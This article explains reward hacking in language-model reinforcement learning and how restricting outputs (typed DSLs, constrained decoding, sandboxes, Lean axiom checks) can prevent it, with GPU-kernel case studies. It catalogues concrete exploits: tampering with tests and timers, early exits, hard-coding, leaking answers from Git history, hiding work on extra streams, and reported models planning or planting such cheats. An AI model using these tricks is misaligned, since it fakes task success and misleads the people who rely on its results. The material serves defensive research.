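# Restricting what an AI model can output to prevent reward hacking

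## Reward hacking and the idea of restricting outputs

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score only stands in for what the designers want, and a model sometimes finds a way to raise it without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Designers can repair the score or punish the cheating they notice. They can also restrict the model's outputs so that the cheat is impossible. For example, they may let the model write only in a small programming language, or run its code only where it cannot reach the tests.

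The problem predates language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, the final project in a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at UT Austin in 1997. Most students entered programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution. It took in the board and output the coordinates of its next move, which could be extremely large. Evolution settled on networks that immediately chose a very distant square. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

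If the network's move format had covered only squares within ten of a piece already in play, the network could not have output the winning trick. On the familiar small board, a format with nine possible values has the same effect. Whoever designed the format would have needed to know only roughly what honest play looks like, not that the other programs had a memory bug. Because the rules specified an infinite board, the format would also have excluded some legal moves, though hardly any that a good player would miss.

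### How a language model earns its reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one, and adds it to the text. Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, describe this as reinforcement learning in which the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the reward usually comes only when the text is complete. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the output is impossible if any of its tokens has probability zero.

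In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a program called a verifier, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, then returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in these two fields as exact. That description fits the check itself, but an answer can pass the check without accomplishing the task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the simple example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. They also cite work on inductive reasoning, where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often skipped the rule and listed each example's label instead. The verifier accepted these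 lists because it checked only whether the labels were correct.

The verifier's score is the proxy reward, and what the designers want is the true objective. Moya and colleagues divide the outputs that a verifier accepts into correct outputs and accepted errors. The expected proxy reward is the probability of a correct output plus the probability of an accepted error, while the true objective is the probability of a correct output alone. If a policy passes the check 40% of the time and a tenth of those passes are accepted errors, it is correct 36% of the time. If more training raises the pass rate, and therefore the proxy reward, to 60%, but half of those passes are accepted errors, the policy is correct only 30% of the time.

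Moya and colleagues also work out that training hurts the true objective whenever the correctness lost to a growing share of cheats exceeds the correctness gained from a rising pass rate. Nothing in the training counters this drift, because the quantity it maximises does not distinguish correct passes from cheats. Many authors use the term reward hacking only for cases like this one, in which the true objective falls. A looser sense covers any gain in proxy reward that does not serve the true objective. It suits the present subject better, because a designer deciding which outputs to forbid wants to exclude useless ones as well as harmful ones.

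### Why one cheat in a group counts for so much

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), makes the problem worse through the way it handles rewards. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update makes that answer's tokens more or less likely. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a verifier gives each answer a reward of one or zero. Either way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an answer compares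 with the others from the same prompt.

A model might make eight attempts at a hard programming problem, of which seven are honest and fail, while the eighth ignores the problem, overwrites the tests and passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. The update therefore moves the policy towards cheating and away from the honest attempts. If only one attempt in a group of 64 passed, and it did so by cheating, its advantage would be nearly 8. If one honest attempt in the group of eight had also passed, it and the cheating attempt would each have received an advantage of about 1.7.

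Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can pass only by cheating. If a restriction blocks the cheat, all eight attempts fail. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A restriction can therefore stop the model from learning to cheat without teaching it to solve the problem. If the problems are too hard for the model, training that seemed to be going well may stall once the restriction is added.

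### Four kinds of restriction

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language made for one kind of task. A typed DSL also keeps track of what sort of value each expression produces and refuses combinations that make no sense. Consider GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks, and in one of them the model calls the existing operator instead of writing a new one:

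`output, (hn, cn) = self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))`

A closed DSL, meaning one that stands alone, might offer loads, stores and arithmetic but no name for that operator, so no code written in it could call the operator. The popular GPU language Triton is not closed, because it is embedded in Python. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that avoid writing the GPU kernel by using ready-made modules from PyTorch, a Python library. However, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) argues that Triton's high level of abstraction makes it easier to build safeguards that run the code and monitor what happens.

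In constrained decoding, before the model draws each token, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For the inductive-reasoning task, a grammar could allow properties and variables but no names for individual examples. After "an object is positive if it is", the model could then continue with "red" but not with "object 7". How much the method prevents depends on what its rules cover. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) points out that a filter that checks only syntax still admits programs with type errors, and presents a stricter filter that also checks types. The filter must also look ahead, so that every beginning it permits has at least one valid ending.

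A test harness is the code that loads a program, runs the tests and reports the result. A sandboxed harness lets the model write any program but limits what that program can access. Lehman and colleagues describe an automatic program repair experiment that scored programs by how closely their output matched target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the target files, which caused the test function to give it and all its peers perfect scores. The program could not have deleted the targets if it had run in a sealed environment containing only its input, with the targets held by a separate process.

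Sealing can also keep a model from looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, compared scores on coding benchmarks under a standard harness and a strict one. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting fell about nine points, from 91.16% to 82.03%. Cursor says such gaps arise because standard scores reflect both coding ability and access to known fixes. The pass rates alone don't show whether the strict harness also broke some honest attempts, and the comparison concerns testing, not training.

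In formal mathematics, the verifier is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. The proof assistant Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. This is useful for drafts, but if solutions containing `sorry` earned reward, a model could earn it without proving the theorem. Comparator, a Lean tool listed on the package index Reservoir, takes a challenge file that states the theorem, a solution file that must prove it, and a list of axioms the proof may assume, three in the example configuration. A solution that uses `sorry` fails because it depends on an axiom that isn't on the list.

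Training requires strict limits on what the assistant can output. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, for which protection against benign mistakes is enough, from possibly malicious ones, which may be designed to mislead. A policy under reward pressure has no intention to mislead, but it produces whatever passes the checks, so a designer is better off planning for the malicious case.

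These four approaches differ in how literally they make an output "impossible to express." Constrained decoding prevents the forbidden text from appearing at all. A model can still write `sorry` in a proof or a delete command in a sandboxed program, but the proof earns no reward and the command has nothing to delete. Designers can enforce a DSL by blocking tokens or by rejection, where the model can write anything but gets no reward for outputs outside the language.

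### Defences that leave the cheat possible

Most work on reward hacking leaves the model's outputs unrestricted. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort existing remedies into richer rewards, limits on how strongly training optimises an imperfect reward, and evaluators that developers keep updating as the model changes. They list sandboxes that a model cannot tamper with under future directions. Other defences use a monitor (a program or second model that looks for cheating) or penalise each cheat found. Under all of these, the model can still produce the cheat, so the defence has to recognise it or make it unrewarding every time it occurs.

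Reward hacking is hard to recognise, even with a complete record of the training run. Moya and colleagues consider a monitor that has every prompt, output and verifier verdict, as well as the policy's internal parameters. They compare a world in which all accepted answers are correct with one in which some are cheats. The verifier accepts the same answers in both worlds, so the two records look alike, and a monitor that has only the record must raise the alarm equally often in both. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness, so it does not apply to a monitor that understands the task. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers and feeding the findings back into training.

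A restriction also brings in outside knowledge, but applies it earlier and to many outputs at once. A designer who removes the existing operator from a DSL has judged, before training starts, that no legitimate solution needs it. That judgement covers every output that would use the operator, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't cover wrong outputs that the DSL can still express.

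Restricting outputs would not prevent another case described by Lehman and colleagues. An evolutionary repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The system made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests. No sensible language for sorting programs can forbid an empty list, because that is the right answer when the input is empty. The solution is a test that also checks whether all the items are still there.

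### Where the idea comes from

People restricted outputs, mostly to save effort, long before they worried about language models cheating. Genetic programming breeds programs by mutation and selection, and a blind search wastes much of its time on nonsensical programs, so researchers narrowed the search with grammars or types. *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2022) traces the history of both approaches, including strongly typed genetic programming, which generates only programs that are valid by construction.

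AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, restricted its moves in the same way that constrained decoding restricts tokens. In chess, it spread its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, most of them illegal in any given position. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest. If four moves are equally likely and one is illegal, each of the other three goes from 25% to 33%.

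Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested this masking in a small strategy game where agents had to harvest resources. Agents with the mask learned the task on all four map sizes, while agents that were penalized for invalid actions instead learned it only on the smallest map. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents still harvested, though less well, and on the largest map they tried to command a unit that was not there about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Training with the mask had given them little reason to avoid invalid actions.

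The rules of chess determine which moves to mask, but programs and proofs have no rules that complete, so someone has to decide what a legitimate solution might need. Any restriction then raises three questions: which exploits it prevents, which correct solutions it excludes and which problems it leaves the model unable to solve, and how the model could still cheat, either through a flaw in the enforcement or within the permitted language.

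## When removing outputs removes the incentive to cheat

If a restriction makes the highest-scoring cheat impossible, training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring output that remains. This output may be an honest solution or another cheat. To predict which, a designer has to compare the proxy reward with the true objective across all the outputs the restriction still permits.

### When two rewards are hackable

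Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. They express the true objective as a second reward, the true reward, so that every policy π has an average proxy reward J₁(π) and an average true reward J₂(π). The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on that set.

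One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot can clean any of eight sets of rooms, including none, and switching from one set to another never raises the score while making the owner worse off. But if the score counts only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two clean.

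Even the first score becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, and another always cleans only the attic. Switching to the second policy raises the average score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the average value to the owner from 1.5 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that random choice almost always has this effect. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two, and that a policy's choice depends only on the current state. Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it. A reward is trivial if every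 policy in the set earns the same amount, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result in a way that is easier to picture. At any policy in the open set, the proxy reward and the true reward each have a direction of change that raises them fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If they are the same throughout the open set, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

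The problem remains even if we consider only policies that a good training run would produce. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best achievable reward. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability at or above a fixed threshold less than 1.

The second theorem covers finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans. For any reward, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, meaning how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the proof needs a slightly stronger condition, that the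 visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

### What this means for a restricted language

The second theorem covers only finite sets of policies, and a small output language doesn't guarantee a finite set. A DSL with a length limit contains finitely many programs, but a policy assigns probabilities to programs, so even a language with two programs allows infinitely many policies, one for each way of dividing the probability between them. The theorem would apply only if the model had to choose from a finite set of fixed distributions.

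The first theorem still applies after we block outputs if we redefine the environment so that its only actions are the permitted outputs. We need to do this because blocking an output fixes its probability at zero, and the set of policies that satisfy this contains no open subset of the original policy space. In the redefined environment, these policies make up the whole policy space.

For a single prompt, the condition is easy to write down if each complete output counts as one action. Let permitted output *i* have probability pᵢ, proxy reward rᵢ and true reward tᵢ. The policy's average proxy reward is the sum of pᵢrᵢ, and its average true reward is the sum of pᵢtᵢ. If neither reward is constant, the two are unhackable over all mixtures only if

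tᵢ = a·rᵢ + b

for every permitted output, with the same b and the same positive a. With many prompts, b may vary from one prompt to the next but a may not. Otherwise the policy could raise its average score by improving on problems that matter little and getting worse on problems that matter a lot. For one prompt and a pass/fail check, the condition says that all passing outputs are equally good, all failing outputs are equally good, and passing outputs are better than failing ones.

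Even when the proxy and true rewards rank individual outputs in the same order, they can rank policies differently. Suppose a working program earns 1 on both, and a program that passes half the tests earns 0.5 on the proxy but only 0.1 on the true reward. A policy that writes a working program 40% of the time, and otherwise one that passes nothing, averages 0.4 on both rewards. A policy that always writes the half-working program averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.1 on the true reward. All three programs are honest, so a restriction aimed at cheating would leave this conflict in place.

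A real network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible programs, so it can't reach every mixture, and the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee a conflict. But two reachable policies are enough for hacking, one that mostly writes a good honest program and one that mostly writes a higher-scoring cheat.

A restriction makes a proxy safe by removing the outputs on which the proxy and the true reward differ. The number of outputs left doesn't determine safety, so a language of a billion programs is safe if the check scores all of them correctly, while a language of two is unsafe if one is a good solution that fails an obscure test and the other is a cheat that passes every test. Removing outputs can never make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, because it only removes policies.

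Experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* confirm that a small set of possible answers gives little protection. To explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, a four-billion-parameter model cited which of the request's ten features had mattered. Apart from penalties for length and for naming the wrong decision, the reward depended only on which features the model cited, and ten features allow just 1,024 combinations. A program can work out exactly which features matter under rules like these, so the experimenters could track the true reward throughout training.

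One proxy reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. A model can pass that check by citing nearly every feature, and the model trained on this proxy learned to do so. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the decision. On rules held back from training, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

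Another proxy used an outdated copy of the rules that lacked one rule. It scored the model's explanations much too low but ranked them in nearly the right order, and the true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. Across the experiments, proxies that scored answers too generously did more damage than equally distorted proxies that scored them too harshly, although the amount of damage varied a lot between setups. This is because the model can learn a bad habit that a generous proxy rewards, while a harsh proxy mostly just fails to reward good attempts.

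### Five outputs, removed one at a time

A made-up programming task shows how a restriction changes what the model learns. The model can write only five programs. A program earns 10 points for passing the tests and up to 5 more for speed. One of the honest solutions uses a library that a restriction might ban.

| Output | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Honest and right | 10 | 10 |
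| Honest and right, using the library | 12 | 12 |
| Hard-coded answers to the tests | 14 | 0 |
| Early exit that reports success | 15 | 0 |

The early exit does no work, so it gets the full speed bonus. Looking up stored answers is faster than computing them. The two rewards agree for the honest programs. A policy that maximises the proxy then behaves as follows.

| Outputs removed | What the policy writes | Proxy reward | True reward |
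|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early exit | 15 | 0 |
| Early exit | Hard-coded answers | 14 | 0 |
| Early exit, library solution | Hard-coded answers | 14 | 0 |
| Early exit, library solution, hard-coded answers | Honest and right | 10 | 10 |
| Early exit, hard-coded answers | Honest and right, using the library | 12 | 12 |

Removing the early exit alone doesn't help, because hard-coding still outscores every honest program. In the third row, the designer stops early exits by forbidding all imports, which also rules out the library. This leaves only three outputs and removes the policy's best honest solution without making the policy any more honest. Once hard-coding is also impossible, the true reward rises from 0 to 10. A narrower ban would have achieved 12, as the final row shows, so the false rejection of the library solution lowers the true reward by 2 points.

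The proxy reward falls from 15 to 10 or 12, so someone watching only the training score would conclude that the restriction had made the model worse.

The example assumes that the model can write the plain honest solution. If it can't, removing the library and both cheats leaves only the wrong program, and every attempt scores 0. If the model can still hard-code answers, that is the only way to score above 0. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that solved standard tasks without cheating sometimes cheated on harder variants. A ban that makes honest work harder could have a similar effect.

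If the designer enforces the restriction by rejecting outputs, the model can still produce them, but their scores change. Suppose the designer gives a proxy reward of 0 to early exits, hard-coded answers and anything that uses the library. The proxy and true rewards are still hackable by the formal definition, because switching from the library solution to the plain honest one raises the proxy reward from 0 to 10 and lowers the true reward from 12 to 10. But a policy that maximises the proxy reward writes the plain honest solution, as it would if the other outputs were impossible.

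Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it gives a good output with a low score the same weight as a bad output with a high score, although training is much less likely to produce the former. They also point out that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking.

With a pass/fail reward, the model's starting point also matters. All four passing programs would earn the same score, so a policy could maximise the proxy with any of them. Moya and colleagues derive a formula for when training increases the cheats' share of the passing outputs, which adds two effects. First, cheats that are already common contribute more to each update, which always favours further cheating. Second, what the model learns about passing instead of failing can make cheats more or less likely relative to correct answers.

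In the simplest case, a policy has one correct output, one cheat and one failing output, with a separate parameter for each. Under the formula, the cheat's share of passing outputs then grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. More generally, when every output has its own parameter, the most common passing output becomes more likely relative to the other passing outputs.

Suppose a model starts out writing a correct program in 10% of attempts, an obvious cheat in 15% and an obscure cheat in 2%. Without a restriction, training makes the obvious cheat more common relative to the correct program. If the restriction blocks only the obvious cheat, the correct program becomes the most common way to pass, and training favours it over the obscure cheat. A real network's outputs share parameters, so the tipping point needn't be where the correct program and the cheat are equally common.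 Still, under a pass/fail reward, blocking the easy cheats may be worthwhile even when a difficult one remains. A speed bonus that favours the obscure cheat would weaken the correct program's advantage.

### Which exploits a restriction can close

Asking a model not to cheat doesn't change what it can output or how each output is rewarded. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, tried such requests in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. According to a table that Rogero reproduces, reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 70% with a request not to reward hack. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it explained that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts.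 These percentages are consistent with about twenty attempts per prompt, so some of the differences may be chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

Whether a restriction can prevent an exploit depends on what the exploit requires. The table below sorts exploits into eight classes and gives the restriction that could prevent each one if implemented correctly.

| Exploit | Restriction that can close it | Why |
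|---|---|---|
| Grader tampering: changing, replacing or ending early the code that computes the reward | Sandboxed harness or closed DSL | The grader runs where the model's code can't reach it, or the language has no commands for files, processes or exits |
| Answer lookup: finding the answer in files, memory, version history or on the network | Sandboxed harness | The model can't read an answer that is absent from everything it can access |
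| Delegation: calling an existing solution instead of writing one | Closed DSL | The language has no name for the existing solution |
| Statement substitution: solving an easier problem under the name of the set one | Locked-down proof assistant | The assistant compares the proved statement with a copy that the model can't edit |
| Unproved assumption: taking a step in a proof as given | Locked-down proof assistant | The assistant lists the axioms behind a proof and rejects any that the designer hasn't approved |
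| Hard-coding: returning the expected results for known cases | DSL or grammar, in part | A ban on large tables or on naming individual cases stops the plainest forms, but honest programs also need constants and conditions |
| Specification gap: a difference between what the check requires and what the designer wanted | None in general | A wrong output can have the same form as a right one |
| Checker bug: an error in the verifier that makes it accept an invalid output | None in general | A narrow language may happen to exclude the trigger, but the designer can't count on it |

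The first five classes need something that honest work doesn't, such as a route to the grader or permission to invent an axiom, while hard-coding mostly uses the same parts as an honest program. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies tasks where a model must repair a real software project and hidden tests decide the reward. Its list of known hacks includes modifying or deleting tests, exiting early with a success status, and writing special cases for the test inputs. A sandbox can stop the first two by keeping the tests and the final verdict away from the model's code, but a special case needs only an ordinary "if" statement, which honest programs also use.

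A model can also tamper with a grader while a program is running. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists monkey-patching (replacing a function in a running program) among the hacks that researchers have documented on RE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. Protecting the test files would not stop this if the model's code and the grader shared a process, because the model could replace the grader's functions in memory.

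Answer lookup is simple to prevent in theory but harder in practice, because a software project can contain many copies of the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes three cases. On a task from Django, a Python web framework, the model used a Git command to display the official fix. In the other two, it copied a finished implementation from a build directory and recovered the code from a parallel source directory. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds that if the project is built with the reference fix applied during task preparation, the build can leave behind files that reveal the solution.

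Each hidden copy works like another high-scoring output in the five-output example, and removing one makes the next more attractive. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. Some of these environments had leaked answers through Git history or by revealing the names of hidden tests, while others were broken. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

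A model can also cheat through the work it submits. METR later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests, according to Rogero. Sealing only the model's workspace would not have prevented this, because the exploits were in work the model was supposed to submit. The process that runs submissions needs to be sealed as well.

Preventing delegation calls for a closed language because honest work often needs the same library that contains the existing solution. For instance, a GPU program embedded in Python may need PyTorch to prepare its inputs. The two corresponding shortcuts in proofs, proving a different theorem and using an unapproved axiom, are easier to rule out because an honest proof needs neither.

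Hard-coding is much harder to separate from honest work. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model during training, in which the model identified tests that only called the main function and checked what it returned. It planned to return success immediately whenever the input was empty. That takes one condition and one return value, and many correct programs handle empty input this way. A grammar could keep individual examples out of the rules in the inductive-reasoning task, but in a general programming language, a ban strong enough to prevent special cases would also rule out many correct programs.

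The usual alternative is to test the program on inputs the model hasn't seen, which lowers the proxy reward of hard-coded answers and leaves the language unchanged. In the five-output example, the score of hard-coded answers would drop from 14 to 0, and the policy would no longer choose them over honest work. But held-out tests don't catch everything. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting it in unambiguous cases, and that adding held-out tests brought only minimal improvement.

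Specification gaps usually call for a change to the check too. In the access-rule experiments, a grammar that allowed at most three citations would have prevented the model from citing eight features, but it would also have prevented a full explanation whenever four features mattered. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends that the reward also measure precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, so that citing irrelevant features lowers the score.

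Checker bugs are even harder to guard against by restricting the language. A designer who knows which construct triggers a bug could ban it, but could usually fix the checker instead. Before anyone has found the bug, a smaller language helps only if it happens to leave out that construct.

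## Choosing a typed language: the example of GPU programs

The designer of a closed language must first decide what to include in it. GPU kernels are the best-documented case. Several teams have trained models to write fast kernels, and most have published the exploits they found and the rules they added in response. Nearly all of them let the model write in a general-purpose language and then banned particular things. Their records show which language features the exploits relied on, and which of those features a legitimate kernel can do without.

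### The task and its two checks

Most of these teams use KernelBench, a set of 250 problems. For each problem, the model gets a short PyTorch program and has to write a faster one that gives the same results. 100 of the problems involve a single operation such as matrix multiplication, 100 combine a few operations, and 50 are complete neural networks. A solution has two parts. The GPU kernel does the arithmetic. The host program runs on the computer's main processor, where it prepares the inputs, launches the kernel and returns the output. The model normally writes both parts, using Triton or CUDA (NVIDIA's extension of C++) for the kernel.

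The verifier runs the reference program and the model's program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding errors. If they match, it also compares the running times. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, combined the two checks into one score:

S = c · (0.3 + T_reference / T_model)

Here c is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, and the two T's are running times. A correct GPU kernel at half the speed of PyTorch scores 0.8. A program that just calls PyTorch scores 1.3, because it is correct and exactly as fast as the reference. Calling PyTorch therefore scores higher than any slower GPU kernel the model writes itself, and at the start of training nearly all of its kernels are slower. Before Baronio and colleagues trained it, QwQ-32B matched PyTorch's speed in only 3% of its attempts, even with eight rounds of revision per attempt.

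### From banned words to checks on what runs

In Baronio and colleagues' early experiments, a smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference into its answer. Sometimes it put a broken GPU kernel in a Python `try` block and called PyTorch in the `except` block, which runs when the `try` block fails. It also wrote solutions that inherited the reference's working code and added only `pass`, Python's empty statement. The team gave zero reward to answers containing `try`, `except`, `pass` or PyTorch's neural-network operators. They also switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, because training reinforces a cheat most when every honest attempt fails.

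QwQ-32B cheated more subtly. On problems that combined several operations, it wrote a GPU kernel for the ones that needed little compute and left the one that needed the most, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The team extended the ban to all PyTorch functional operators. But they couldn't ban the whole library, because every solution had to be a PyTorch module, and the prompt allowed the parts of PyTorch that store a network's parameters. Word bans could also reject legitimate Python programs that contain `try` or `pass`.

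One flaw was in the harness, which ran the reference program first. The model's program could then receive the same stretch of GPU memory for its output, so if it computed only part of the answer, the reference's leftover values filled in the rest. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's program first. More than a year later, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) still includes a safeguard against the same exploit.

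Word bans also do nothing to protect the timer. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the speed of its programs and found that 82 of the 250 ran some of their work untimed. A GPU can work through several queues, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so these programs put work on other streams, and the timer stopped before that work had finished. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt wouldn't be enough, and made the timer wait for every stream.

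Their model also changed the problem's settings, for instance by shrinking the batch of inputs. In other programs, it stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the stored result when that address came up again. This should have failed the correctness check, but a few programs passed because the check tolerated small differences. GitHub users discovered another trick, lazy evaluation, in which the program returned an object that looked like an array of numbers but did no arithmetic until the correctness check read it, after timing had ended. Li and colleagues then required the output to be a standard PyTorch array with its own memory.

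Any of these programs could contain a valid GPU kernel, because the cheating happened in the host program, which used streams, dictionaries and classes available to any Python program.

Switching to a DSL doesn't help if the model still writes Python around it. With Triton, a simple syntax check confirms that the answer contains a function marked as a Triton GPU kernel. *TritonRL* gives an example in which the marked function only copies data while PyTorch does the matrix multiplication. Its stricter check also looks for PyTorch modules, confirms that the program calls the kernel, and uses a language model to judge whether the kernel does the required work. Scores under the two checks differ greatly, especially on problems with several operations. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

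| Model | One operation, syntax check only | One operation, stricter check | Several operations, syntax check only | Several operations, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no Triton training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, one version | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |

AutoTriton was trained using reinforcement learning with a syntax check, and almost all of its apparent success on the harder problems disappears under the stricter check. The Qwen3-8B row shows that models delegate even without such training. TritonRL's own model, trained with the stricter check, lost only three points on single operations but 54 on combined operations, which its training problems didn't include. Some of the drop may be false rejections, because a language model makes part of the judgement.

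*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* adds an analysis of the program's structure. The analysis starts at the main class, follows every name the code mentions, and gives zero reward if none of them leads to a GPU kernel. By that rule, it should catch two of the paper's six hacks: calling the existing operator with no GPU kernel at all, and defining a GPU kernel that nothing calls. The other four would pass, because the code does mention the GPU kernel:

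- The program passes the finished answer through a GPU kernel that only copies it.
- The GPU kernel adds zeros or multiplies by ones.
- The program runs a GPU kernel and discards the result.
- The call to the GPU kernel sits in a branch that never runs.

A second copy of GPT-5 has to recognise these, with a prompt that lists known hacks and provides a category for unknown ones.

In all six hacks, something other than the new GPU kernel produces the answer, usually an existing PyTorch operator. If the language left out these operators, a program whose kernel only copies data or adds zeros, or never runs, would fail the correctness check, so several detectors would no longer be needed.

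*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional` while the model's program runs, rather than banning them in the program's text, so disguising a call in the source code doesn't help. File permissions stop the model from editing the test and timing scripts, and the model has no web search. But the ban covers only one module, and a program can reach the same PyTorch operations in other ways. For example, Python's `@` operator multiplies two PyTorch matrices without calling `torch.nn.functional`.

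Dai and colleagues also replaced the raw speedup with four reward levels, from −1 for a wrong answer to 3 for a program that takes over 5% less time than both PyTorch baselines. They chose levels because some problems are much easier to speed up than others. With these levels, a fake eighteenfold speedup would also earn no more than a real 6% cut in running time.

### How many exploits a closed language could remove

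Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted how often each exploit occurred. Their benchmark, built at NVIDIA, has 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. It compares each GPU kernel with an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows:

T_min = max(arithmetic operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

A GPU kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a chosen baseline and 1 if it reaches this limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores about 0.67. A kernel that runs faster than the limit is inspected for cheating, or for a mistake in the estimate of the limit.

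When NVIDIA ran AI agents on the problems, its checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The harness checked for extra threads and for timing functions that the program had replaced, and a language model read the code. Four kinds of exploit accounted for most of the flagged submissions.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering precision, for example by computing in 16 bits and converting the result to 32 | 259 | 6.4% |
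| Overriding timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on unsynchronised streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Replaying output cached during the correctness check | 67 | 1.6% |

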